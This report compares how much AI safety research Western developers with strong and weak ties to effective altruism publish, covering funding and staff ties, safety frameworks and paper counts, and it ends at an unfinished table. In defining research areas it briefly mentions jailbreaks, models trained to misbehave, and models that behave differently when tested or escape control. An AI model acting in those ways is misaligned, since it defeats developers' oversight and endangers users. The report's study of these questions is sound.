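# Safety research at Western AI developers with few ties to effective altruism

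## What is being compared, and what could the comparison show?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals nobody gave it. Universities and non-profit institutes do much of this work. Among companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish most of the research on the most severe risks, and all three have had links to effective altruism, a social movement that takes those risks seriously. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are also large Western developers but have fewer such links. Their publications therefore bear on whether companies do safety research because they are Western or because people with particular concerns founded them, fund them and work in them.

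Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its followers donate to charities they judge unusually effective and often choose careers on the same grounds. They try to weigh everyone's interests equally, and many conclude that preventing a catastrophe deserves priority and see advanced AI as one of the main possible causes. Coefficient Giving, an affiliated funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025 to causes including global health, farm animal welfare and risks from AI. A documented tie between a company and the movement is a publicly recorded link, such as funding, a board seat, a founder's or employee's own statement, or a hiring or mentoring programme.

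Extreme-risk research is technical work meant to help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It includes alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Other parts are scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise a system whose work is too long or difficult for them to check unaided, and dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with a biological or cyber attack, or carry one out itself.

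Broad safety research, the larger category, covers all work on making AI reliable, fair, private, secure or harmless, including filters for abusive language and methods that stop a model from leaking personal data. Some work is hard to place in one category. A defence against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) protects a company from embarrassment and may also stop someone from getting instructions for making a weapon. How people classify such work when they count safety papers can change the ranking.

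Companies also publish safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds. Anthropic's policy at the time, for example, placed one threshold at a model that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Under policies of this kind, a company tests each new model and tries to draw out everything it can do. If the model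 is near a threshold, the company must guard the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) more closely against theft and add safeguards against misuse. Most of the policies also set conditions for holding back a release.

A company's safety output includes papers, tools, frameworks and test reports, but output is an imperfect sign of effort. One commenter on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objected that laboratories publish little of their work on frontier language models, so outsiders cannot work out what fraction of it concerns safety. The commenter also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of natural science, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research than it may be. Counting safety papers instead of calculating their share of all research avoids the second problem but not the first, because outsiders cannot tell a company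 with a busy safety team that keeps its work secret from a company with no safety team.

### The seven developers

A developer trains at the frontier if its newest general-purpose model competes with the best anywhere. This matters for the comparison because a company with weaker models has less reason to test them for abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

The high-tie developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the strength of their ties differs and has changed over time. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It has no parent company and earns its money from its Claude models, which it sells largely to businesses and software developers. Its Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the strongest models in the world in late 2026. OpenAI also trains frontier models, and makes ChatGPT and the GPT-6 family, whose top model is Astra. Google DeepMind, which trains frontier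 models too, is Google's AI laboratory and so part of Alphabet, whose main business is advertising. Its Gemini models run inside Google's products.

The low-tie developers are a more mixed group. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns most of its money from advertising. Its current models are called Muse. Some of its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download and modify them, and others are closed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok chatbot and belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company. It renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after the merger (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), but the older name is still more familiar. SpaceX's AI segment, which also rents out computing capacity, took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and became the group's largest source of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past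 Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine leading AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers Meta and xAI but not Microsoft or Amazon. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and omitting Microsoft and Amazon would be harder to defend six months later.

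For years Microsoft relied on OpenAI for the models in its products. Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*. In August and September the company trained a base model with 2.8 trillion parameters, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia processors over 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). In October Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told employees that Microsoft now had a better base model than the one underneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, which cites Business Insider. The claim rests on confidential internal tests, and OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-6. The models Microsoft sells compete on price. According to Microsoft AI's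 *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), its new coding model achieves 96% of the performance of Opus 5.5 for 5% of the cost. Microsoft therefore trains at roughly frontier scale but has not yet shown a frontier model to outsiders.

Amazon is a retailer that also owns the cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS). For most of the time since ChatGPT appeared, its main role in AI was hosting other developers such as Anthropic (Herrera 2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*). But in July 2026 it began retiring most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model (Constantin 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*), and on 1 December it released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Ergo scored slightly above both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on one public-style coding benchmark. On a set of tasks from Amazon's own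 businesses, which the developers had kept out of the training data, it scored 65.4, against 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for Astra. Amazon (2026) considers the second test more objective. Ergo did beat the previous generation of closed models on that test, so Amazon is roughly one generation behind the frontier. It intends to train larger models, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

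### Two explanations for one gap

Commentators often say that Western developers publish more work on frontier safety than Chinese ones. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, asks why a country so fixated on regulating AI should trail the United States on something as basic as safeguards against misuse. Counts of papers give the commentators' claim some support. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the three largest producers of articles related to AI safety. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, is the only institution in the top ten from outside the United States. But the count defines safety broadly and mixes universities with companies, so it is weak evidence of what a Chinese developer does about extreme risks.

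The gap may also be closing. In a database kept by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, the number of Chinese safety papers rises from a couple a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the AI podcast host Nathan Labenz compares this with his own estimate of 50 to a few hundred a month for the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world. That estimate is rough, and at its lower end there would be no gap in volume left to explain. But these figures also cover whole countries, so they don't explain why the companies with the best-known programmes of extreme-risk research are all Western.

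Anthropic and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, differ both in where they are based and in their ties to effective altruism, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these differences. Effective altruism developed in Britain and the United States. In China, people who share its worries about AI seem to work mostly in universities and local government, and seldom run leading laboratories.

A little algebra makes the problem plain. Let *Y* be a developer's extreme-risk output. Let *W* equal 1 for a Western company and 0 for a Chinese one, and let *E* equal 1 for a high-tie developer and 0 for any other. The simplest model is

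*Y* = *a* + *bW* + *cE*

where *a* is the Chinese baseline, *b* is whatever a Western location adds and *c* is whatever the presence of effective altruists adds. Subtract DeepSeek from Anthropic and the result is *b* + *c*. No quantity of further data on those two companies will divide the sum. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have *W* = 1 and *E* = 0, so the difference between them and the Chinese developers gives *b*, and the difference between Anthropic and them gives *c*.

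If location is what matters, *b* is large, *c* is close to zero, and the four should resemble Anthropic. This is plausible because they recruit from the same graduate programmes as Anthropic, send papers to the same conferences and answer to the same journalists and legislators. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. On this hypothesis, Meta, with its long record of open research, should have a substantial programme in interpretability and oversight. xAI should publish thorough tests of Grok for dangerous capabilities and explain how it uses the results. Microsoft and Amazon came late to the frontier and might lag, but their extreme-risk work should grow along with their models.

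If the presence of effective altruists matters, *b* is small and the four should resemble Chinese developers. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the three large Chinese companies in its index, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, had published a full safety framework by June 2026, and it criticised Z.ai for leaving the question of existential risk to government guidance. But Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, and Z.ai had built some safety research into its products. The four would therefore do a fair amount of safety work that customers or regulators ask for, and little on the chance that a very capable system escapes control. Meta would publish many papers on safety in the broad sense and few on extreme risks. xAI, a young company without a long research tradition, would publish little of either kind.

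For Microsoft and Amazon in particular, broad safety research cannot distinguish between the two hypotheses, because a cloud company has a commercial reason to do it wherever it is and whoever works there. AWS now sells a service named Greenlight that turns plain-language instructions into rules for AI agents and checks them separately from the model (ETV Bharat, *AWS re:Invent 20926*, 2026). Businesses that let software issue refunds will pay for such a service. The two hypotheses make different predictions about research with no obvious buyer, such as a study of whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

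Intermediate results are possible too, since *b* and *c* can both be positive. *c* could also be zero or negative. AI Frontiers' *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies. If that is right, ties might bring a company reputation and recruits without making it more cautious. The comparison also cannot show whether such ties would have the same effect outside the West, because no leading Chinese developer is known to have strong ties to effective altruism.

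### What a natural experiment needs

A randomised experiment would settle the question cleanly, but nobody can assign effective altruists to some companies at random and keep them out of others. The next best thing is a natural experiment, which compares cases that circumstances have exposed to a supposed cause with cases they have not. The classic example is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water to the same districts, often to neighbouring houses. One drew it from a stretch of the Thames full of sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream. The households were otherwise much alike, and few had chosen their water with cholera in mind. Far more people died in the houses with the dirty supply, so Snow could attribute the difference to the water.

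A comparison gives stronger evidence of causation when exposure is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome. AI companies are far from meeting this condition. People who already worry about AI tend to join the effective altruism movement, found or seek out companies that share the worry, such as Anthropic, and do safety research there. The worry could produce both the ties and the research, so the ties would predict the research without causing it. A third factor like this is called a confounder, and founders' beliefs are only one possible example.

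A natural experiment also needs the unexposed cases to stay unexposed, and the business links among the seven companies make that doubtful. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and, as Exame notes, holds a licence to its models and products until 2032. Amazon hosts Anthropic and sells OpenAI's security models. SpaceX's coding tool will offer customers the GPT-6 models under an agreement of December 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. A low-tie developer that resells a high-tie developer's model benefits from safety research it did not do, and may see less need to do its own. Microsoft has begun to loosen this connection. It stresses in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) that it built one of its in-house models with "zero distillation", meaning without training it on another model's outputs. As Microsoft and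 Amazon rely more on their own models, they will have to test those models themselves or leave them untested, so their safety output will be better evidence than it was when they mostly resold other companies' work.

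## How strong are each developer's ties to effective altruism?

Whether a developer is "high-tie" or "low-tie" depends on which ties are counted and on the year. In 2018 OpenAI had a director from the effective altruism movement's largest funder, but it has none today. xAI never had such a director, but for at least about two years it had a safety adviser whose non-profit depended on the same funder.

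The table below sorts documented ties into four kinds: money, founders and directors, staff and advisers, and hiring and mentoring. Money means a grant or investment from a person or organisation in the effective altruism movement. Founders, directors, staff and advisers count as ties if they have called themselves effective altruists, worked for one of the movement's organisations or taken a public step such as signing its giving pledge. Hiring and mentoring covers recruitment at the movement's events and teaching in programmes that its funders support, such as MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers.

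The Giving What We Can pledge is the easiest of these ties to count because signatories' names are public. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give at least 10% of their income to fighting global poverty, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.

This report does not count former employers, co-authors or ordinary commercial links as ties to effective altruism. Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, wrote a 2025 paper on superintelligence strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later ran Meta's AI laboratory. Co-writing the paper is not evidence that Schmidt or Wang is an effective altruist. Amazon and Google had put billions of dollars into Anthropic by the end of 2023 (Kantrowitz, 2023, *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*), but they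 did so as investors and cloud providers.

| Developer | Money | Founders and boards | Staff and advisers | Hiring and mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early investments from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz (2021) and Sam Bankman-Fried (2022) | Three co-founders signed the pledge, the first in 2010; a fourth called himself an effective altruist (2019); the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee (2025) | More than 60 current and former staff signed the pledge (by 2026); Holden Karnofsky joined (2025) | Three recruiters registered for an effective altruism conference (2026); researchers mentor in MATS |
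| OpenAI | $30 million from Open Philanthropy (2017) | Karnofsky on the board (2017–2021); two other directors with links to the movement (until 2023) | A few may have registered for the 2026 conference | None established |
| Google DeepMind | Early investment from Tallinn (before 2014) | None established | One research leader has written as a member of the movement (2022); a few may have registered for the 2026 conference | Researchers mentor in MATS |
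| xAI | None established | Elon Musk praised MacAskill's book (2022) | Hendrycks as adviser (2023 to at least April 2025) | None in xAI's name |
| Meta | None established | Moskovitz co-founded Facebook (2004) and left in 2008 | A few may have registered for the 2026 conference | None established |
| Microsoft | None established | None established | None established | None established |
| Amazon | None established | None established | None established | None established |

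"None established" means that no ties have been documented, though some may still exist. Reporters have covered Anthropic's links to the movement for years and have shown much less interest in any Amazon may have. Microsoft and Amazon together employ well over a million people, some of whom have very probably signed the pledge without any press coverage.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented tie is a grant that Open Philanthropy (2017) announced in March 2017, which would give OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research wherever there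 was promising work to do.

So the grant was a deliberate attempt to make an AI company do more safety research, which is the effect at issue here. But Open Philanthropy chose a company that was already inclined to do such research. It judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned" with it, and OpenAI had approached it first to ask about funding for safety research. Some of the safety work that followed would presumably have happened without the grant. One question Open Philanthropy listed for its later reviews was whether the partnership had made any concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

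Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with five colleagues. Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help shape its safety strategy (Fortune, 2025). Two other directors with links to the movement left OpenAI's board after it tried to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Many of OpenAI's ties to effective altruism thus moved to Anthropic with a handful of people, so the two companies are not independent cases.

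Anthropic's early money came largely from people in or near the effective altruism movement. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, led its first investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested early. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known donor, invested through his cryptocurrency businesses, and their bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024.

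Money now looks likely to flow the other way. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the company's November 2026 listing price. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the promises are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them. Some of the money will probably go to causes that effective altruists favour, which gives the movement a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

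Four of Anthropic's seven founders have documented ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, as a graduate student in 2010. Tom Brown and Jack Clark also signed, according to Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. Ben Mann published a blog post in 2019 entitled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

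The numbers are larger among staff, but the proportions are small. The Financial Times, whose figure Dagens PS repeats, counted more than 60 current and former employees who had signed the pledge. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed, so known signatories make up around 1% of the workforce, even if all of them still work there. Transformer, whose main funder is Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, thinks the true number is in the dozens and may be in the hundreds. It also found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. Fewer than 15 people from those four companies had therefore registered, and without a breakdown by company, that figure cannot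 establish a tie for any one of them.

Anthropic's leaders have nonetheless distanced themselves from effective altruism. Curi and Caputo (2026) collect the main statements in *Scoop*. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the document setting out how Claude should behave, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement. Daniela Amodei has since compared the relationship to sharing parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party.

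Any company that wants government contracts has an obvious motive for such denials. In September 2026 a memo by one of Donald Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House, portraying effective altruism as a fringe cult and naming both Amodeis among the people who built its network. But the adviser also had a motive to exaggerate. MacAskill, Ord, Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the movement's early organisations, and Dario Amodei was one of their early donors and later Karnofsky's housemate. The denials are also compatible with the table, since people can sign a pledge at 27 or marry into the movement's inner circle without calling themselves effective altruists. The denials are relevant to how far the movement's ideas guide the company today, but outsiders can only guess at that.

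Anthropic also has ties to effective altruism through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the company's directors, but the trust's power is limited. In 2025 the trustees included the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, used to be managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. However, Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's listing filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee, the chief executive of Novartis and a former official in Trump's first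 White House, have no established tie to the movement.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind belongs in the high-tie group mostly because of its staff. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said DeepMind and OpenAI were the two organisations that best met its criteria for close involvement, but it never gave DeepMind a grant comparable to OpenAI's or took a seat on its board. DeepMind had belonged to Google since 2014 and had little need for charitable funding. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, but he could not have had any influence as a shareholder after the sale.

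The links are easier to find among staff below the company's leadership. Neel Nanda, who has led its interpretability work, wrote a post in 2022 advising fellow effective altruists on how to explain their ideas to newcomers. He and several colleagues also mentor researchers in MATS. They choose research projects and train junior staff, so they may affect what the company publishes more than a distant board member would, but they do not decide how much of Google's budget goes to safety.

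### xAI

xAI is the hardest company to place, because its founder and its best-known adviser have both spent years warning about AI.

Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research in 2015, and helped to create OpenAI the same year to guard against the dangers he saw. In August 2022 he recommended MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, a book on why people alive now should give great weight to the interests of future generations, and called it "a close match for my philosophy". MacAskill had reportedly put him in touch with Bankman-Fried. In March 2023 Musk signed the Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He launched xAI that July.

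The tie is weak, because agreeing with a book doesn't amount to joining a movement, and the Institute, though it works on large-scale risk, is not formally an effective altruist organisation. The gift evidently hasn't made the Institute's panel lenient towards xAI, since the panel gave the company an F in 2026.

Hendrycks is a closer link to the movement. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, and became xAI's safety adviser in the year it launched (Time profiled him in the role). At the time, his centre received over 90% of its funding through Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat, which described xAI in its headline as the fourth top laboratory concerned with an AI apocalypse. Hendrycks became interested in effective altruism as an undergraduate and completed a programme run by 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, but he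 told the press in 2024 that he was not a member. Under this report's coding rules, his centre's funding counts as a tie, but his opinions do not because he has disclaimed the label.

Hendrycks still advised xAI in April 2025, for a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's profile for a conference in Singapore. That is the latest firm date for the role, which may have ended since. MATS's *Dan Hendrycks* lists him as a mentor for his centre, not for xAI. He had also become an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels training data (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). An unpaid adviser who also runs a non-profit and advises a second company cannot do the work of a safety department.

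As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team or any continuing engagement with existential risk. xAI's rank in the institute's index had fallen from fourth to seventh of nine in about half a year. Musk's worries and his adviser's credentials had not produced an organisation to act on those worries. Perhaps Musk's concern weakened once he had his own company to build. Or perhaps the adviser, who lacked even the vote that Karnofsky had at OpenAI, could change little without a budget, a staff and a say over releases.

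### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta is connected to effective altruism through Moskovitz, whose fortune from Facebook shares provided much of the money for the movement's AI grants. He left the company in 2008, before most of the movement's organisations existed, and the money went from Facebook to the movement, so this connection doesn't give effective altruists a say at Meta.

All three companies have hired people from the high-tie developers. Shengjia Zhao left OpenAI in 2025 and became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, co-founded DeepMind. David Luan, a former vice-president at OpenAI, joined Amazon in 2024 to work on AI agents. None of these people moved as a safety researcher or has an established tie to effective altruism. Experienced staff may still bring safety methods with them. If Microsoft adopted a testing practice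 from Google DeepMind this way, its safety research output would rise without any change in its ties, and the contrast between high-tie and low-tie developers would shrink.

### Concern about AI without effective altruism

Several people who run AI companies fear the technology but don't belong to the effective altruism movement. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement from Hendrycks's centre that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Altman publicly criticised effective altruism the same year. Curi and Caputo report that in September 2026 Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development. Such calls commit a company to little when they depend on everyone else slowing down too, and the Future of Life Institute found that condition in every call for a pause that the high-tie companies had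 made by that summer.

Many effective altruists work on causes other than AI. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 argument about saving a drowning child inspired the movement, told the Associated Press in a report carried by KSL that the coming wealth from AI was a chance to reduce extreme poverty. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, hopes some of that wealth will pay for research on the welfare of wild animals. The ties in the table therefore don't necessarily reflect views about AI. When Dario Amodei signed his pledge in 2010, for example, he promised to give money to effective charities, so his signature is good evidence of a tie to the movement but not of what he then thought about AI.

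Effective altruism shares many members with rationalism, a community that grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, so a count of ties to effective altruism will also reflect some rationalist influence. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and someone at an AI company may have learned the worry from him and only later met effective altruists.

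The high-tie companies had both ties to effective altruism and concern about large-scale risks from AI, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that reducing these risks was among the important motives of all three companies when they began. The paper nevertheless leaves values out of its forecast of what the companies would research, partly because rising profits might weaken the influence of those values. xAI is the only low-tie company whose founder clearly shared the concern. Its record suggests that a founder's concern is not enough by itself, but one company with an unusual owner is weak evidence.

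### A graded ordering

As of the end of 2026, Anthropic has by far the strongest ties. It is the only company with a tie in every column, and several of them are current. OpenAI ranks second based on its whole history, followed by Google DeepMind and then xAI. Meta ranks lower, with no confirmed current tie, and Microsoft and Amazon share last place.

OpenAI clearly ranked first before Anthropic existed. Judged only on present ties, it could now rank below Google DeepMind, whose safety researchers with links to the movement did not leave in 2023. Giving more weight to how leaders describe themselves than to their marriages or past donations would move Anthropic closer to the others, but it would almost certainly still rank first. A survey of staff at Microsoft and Amazon might move them above Meta.

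The most consequential dispute is over how to classify xAI. In late 2023, its founder had endorsed MacAskill's philosophy and one of its advisers had a centre that depended on Open Philanthropy's grants, so an observer could reasonably have ranked xAI's ties level with Google DeepMind's. Classifying xAI as having few ties now that its poor safety record is known risks choosing the label to fit the result. If the two companies' ties are about equal, ties cannot explain why the Future of Life Institute scored Google DeepMind at 2.01 and xAI at 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3.

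## How much safety research does each developer publish?

Between January 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 114 pieces of research on extreme risks from AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta published nine and xAI none. But in a broader count that includes topics such as fairness, Microsoft and Amazon published far more safety articles than OpenAI or Anthropic. The ranking depends on what counts as safety research and where researchers looked for it.

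### The narrow count

The Institute's 2026 index gives the number of items for each year up to 31 May 2026.

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed this edition of the index, so there was no newer count.

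An item qualifies if it is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". Interpretability, scalable oversight and dangerous-capability evaluations qualify, as do unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model) and work on "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour). Research that mainly makes models more capable doesn't qualify. Neither do model cards (the reports that accompany new models) or papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Code, data and model weights can count, but companies almost always release them with a paper. xAI has published a risk management framework, but this is a policy rather than research, so xAI's total is zero.

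Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 for AI Lab Watch, his project for comparing companies' safety practices. The Institute's staff extended it to May 2026 and added entries for xAI and four other companies. Because different people applied the rule before and after mid-2025, small changes around that time are hard to interpret. For example, Meta has three items in early 2026 but only one in all of 2025, which could mean that it published more research or that the staff applied the rule more loosely.

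The narrow count has no figure for Microsoft or Amazon, but that doesn't mean they published nothing. AI Lab Watch's scorecard (2025) covers Microsoft but not Amazon. In July 2025 it gave Microsoft 15% for "boosting safety research", compared with 68% for Anthropic, 56% for DeepMind, 37% for OpenAI, 28% for Meta and 0% for xAI. These grades don't simply follow the number of papers. Meta's grade was half of DeepMind's, although by the end of 2024 Meta had only five items on the list and DeepMind had 24. Still, the grades suggest that Microsoft falls between Meta and xAI on this kind of work.

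Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. Suppose that a company's papers appear at random around a steady average rate. A company that averages 9 papers over a period of this length would publish between 4 and 15 about 95% of the time. It would almost never publish 28, so luck does not explain the gap between Meta and OpenAI. But an average of 43 could easily produce either Anthropic's 46 papers or Google DeepMind's 40. Meta's yearly figures are much too small to show a trend.

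Inconsistent selection of papers is a bigger worry than luck. Stein-Perlman warned in *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* that his choices were somewhat inconsistent and his spreadsheet unreliable. He mostly ignored collaborations between companies and outside researchers, including work done through MATS, where Anthropic and Google DeepMind staff mentor researchers. This probably lowers those two companies' totals, and it would also lower Meta's if Meta did much of its extreme-risk work with universities.

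### The broad count

In its almanac of published research, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, credits Google with 363 articles on AI safety for 2019 to 2024, Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241, Amazon with 194 and Meta with 124. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so neither can have more than 76, the tenth company's total.

By this measure, the contrast between developers with many ties to effective altruism and those with few disappears, and may reverse. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together have 644 articles, compared with at most 515 for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

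ETO deliberately defines safety research broadly. Its *Documentation* for a related dataset says there is "no objectively correct answer" to whether a given article is AI safety research. ETO aims to include whatever specialists would consider highly relevant. To identify safety articles, it first wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and tested them on a development set. It kept the rules that were correct for at least 74% of the articles they selected. It used those rules to roughly label a larger set, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database. The 74% applies to the individual rules, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the final count, but this method will include some articles that aren't about safety.

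The results include a lot of work that has little to do with catastrophe. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes clusters of articles on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning, data poisoning (an attacker corrupting the data a model learns from) and out-of-distribution detection (noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data). Most of this research would be useful to a bank that uses software to approve loans.

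The almanac also omits work that companies publish only on their own websites. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its main database, an "article" must appear in a journal, on a preprint server or in a similar venue. This excludes some of Anthropic's research, which appears only as posts on its own site. The almanac also cannot attribute a paper to a company if the database has no record of where the authors work, and ETO acknowledges that some articles lack this information.

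Data on where authors work can affect the ranking a good deal. The older ETO post ranked Google first in the world by number of safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes better affiliation data and a new date range, 2019 to 2024. In the updated almanac, Google ranks seventh, behind six universities and research institutes, with Carnegie Mellon first at 646 articles. Google's research is unlikely to have changed that much between the two editions.

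Microsoft's safety articles average about 100 citations each, fewer than Google's 200 but more than Meta's 71 or Amazon's 59. Citations show that other researchers use the work, but not that it concerns extreme risks.

### Papers and citations

A third count uses a definition between these two. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

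Their definition covers technical and policy research on every stage of a model's life, including harms that appear only after people start using it. Studies of biased medical advice or hallucinations could count. But the search is limited to generative AI, so it leaves out much of the older work on fairness and reliability that the ETO almanac includes.

Strauss and colleagues also divide credit for joint papers. If *k* of a paper's *n* authors work at a company, the company gets *k*/*n* of the paper and the same fraction of its citations. ETO instead credits an organisation with a whole article if at least one author works there. A paper with one Microsoft employee among twenty authors therefore adds 1 to Microsoft's total in the ETO almanac, but would add only 0.05 under Strauss and colleagues' method.

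The table below shows the company figures from Strauss and colleagues alongside the other two counts. The Strauss figures cover all generative-AI papers, not just those on safety, so they are more useful for measuring how much each company publishes than for ranking companies on safety.

| Developer | Narrow safety count, 2023–May 2026 | Broad safety count, 2019–2024 | All generative-AI papers, 2020–March 2025 | Citations of those papers |
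|---|---|---|---|---|
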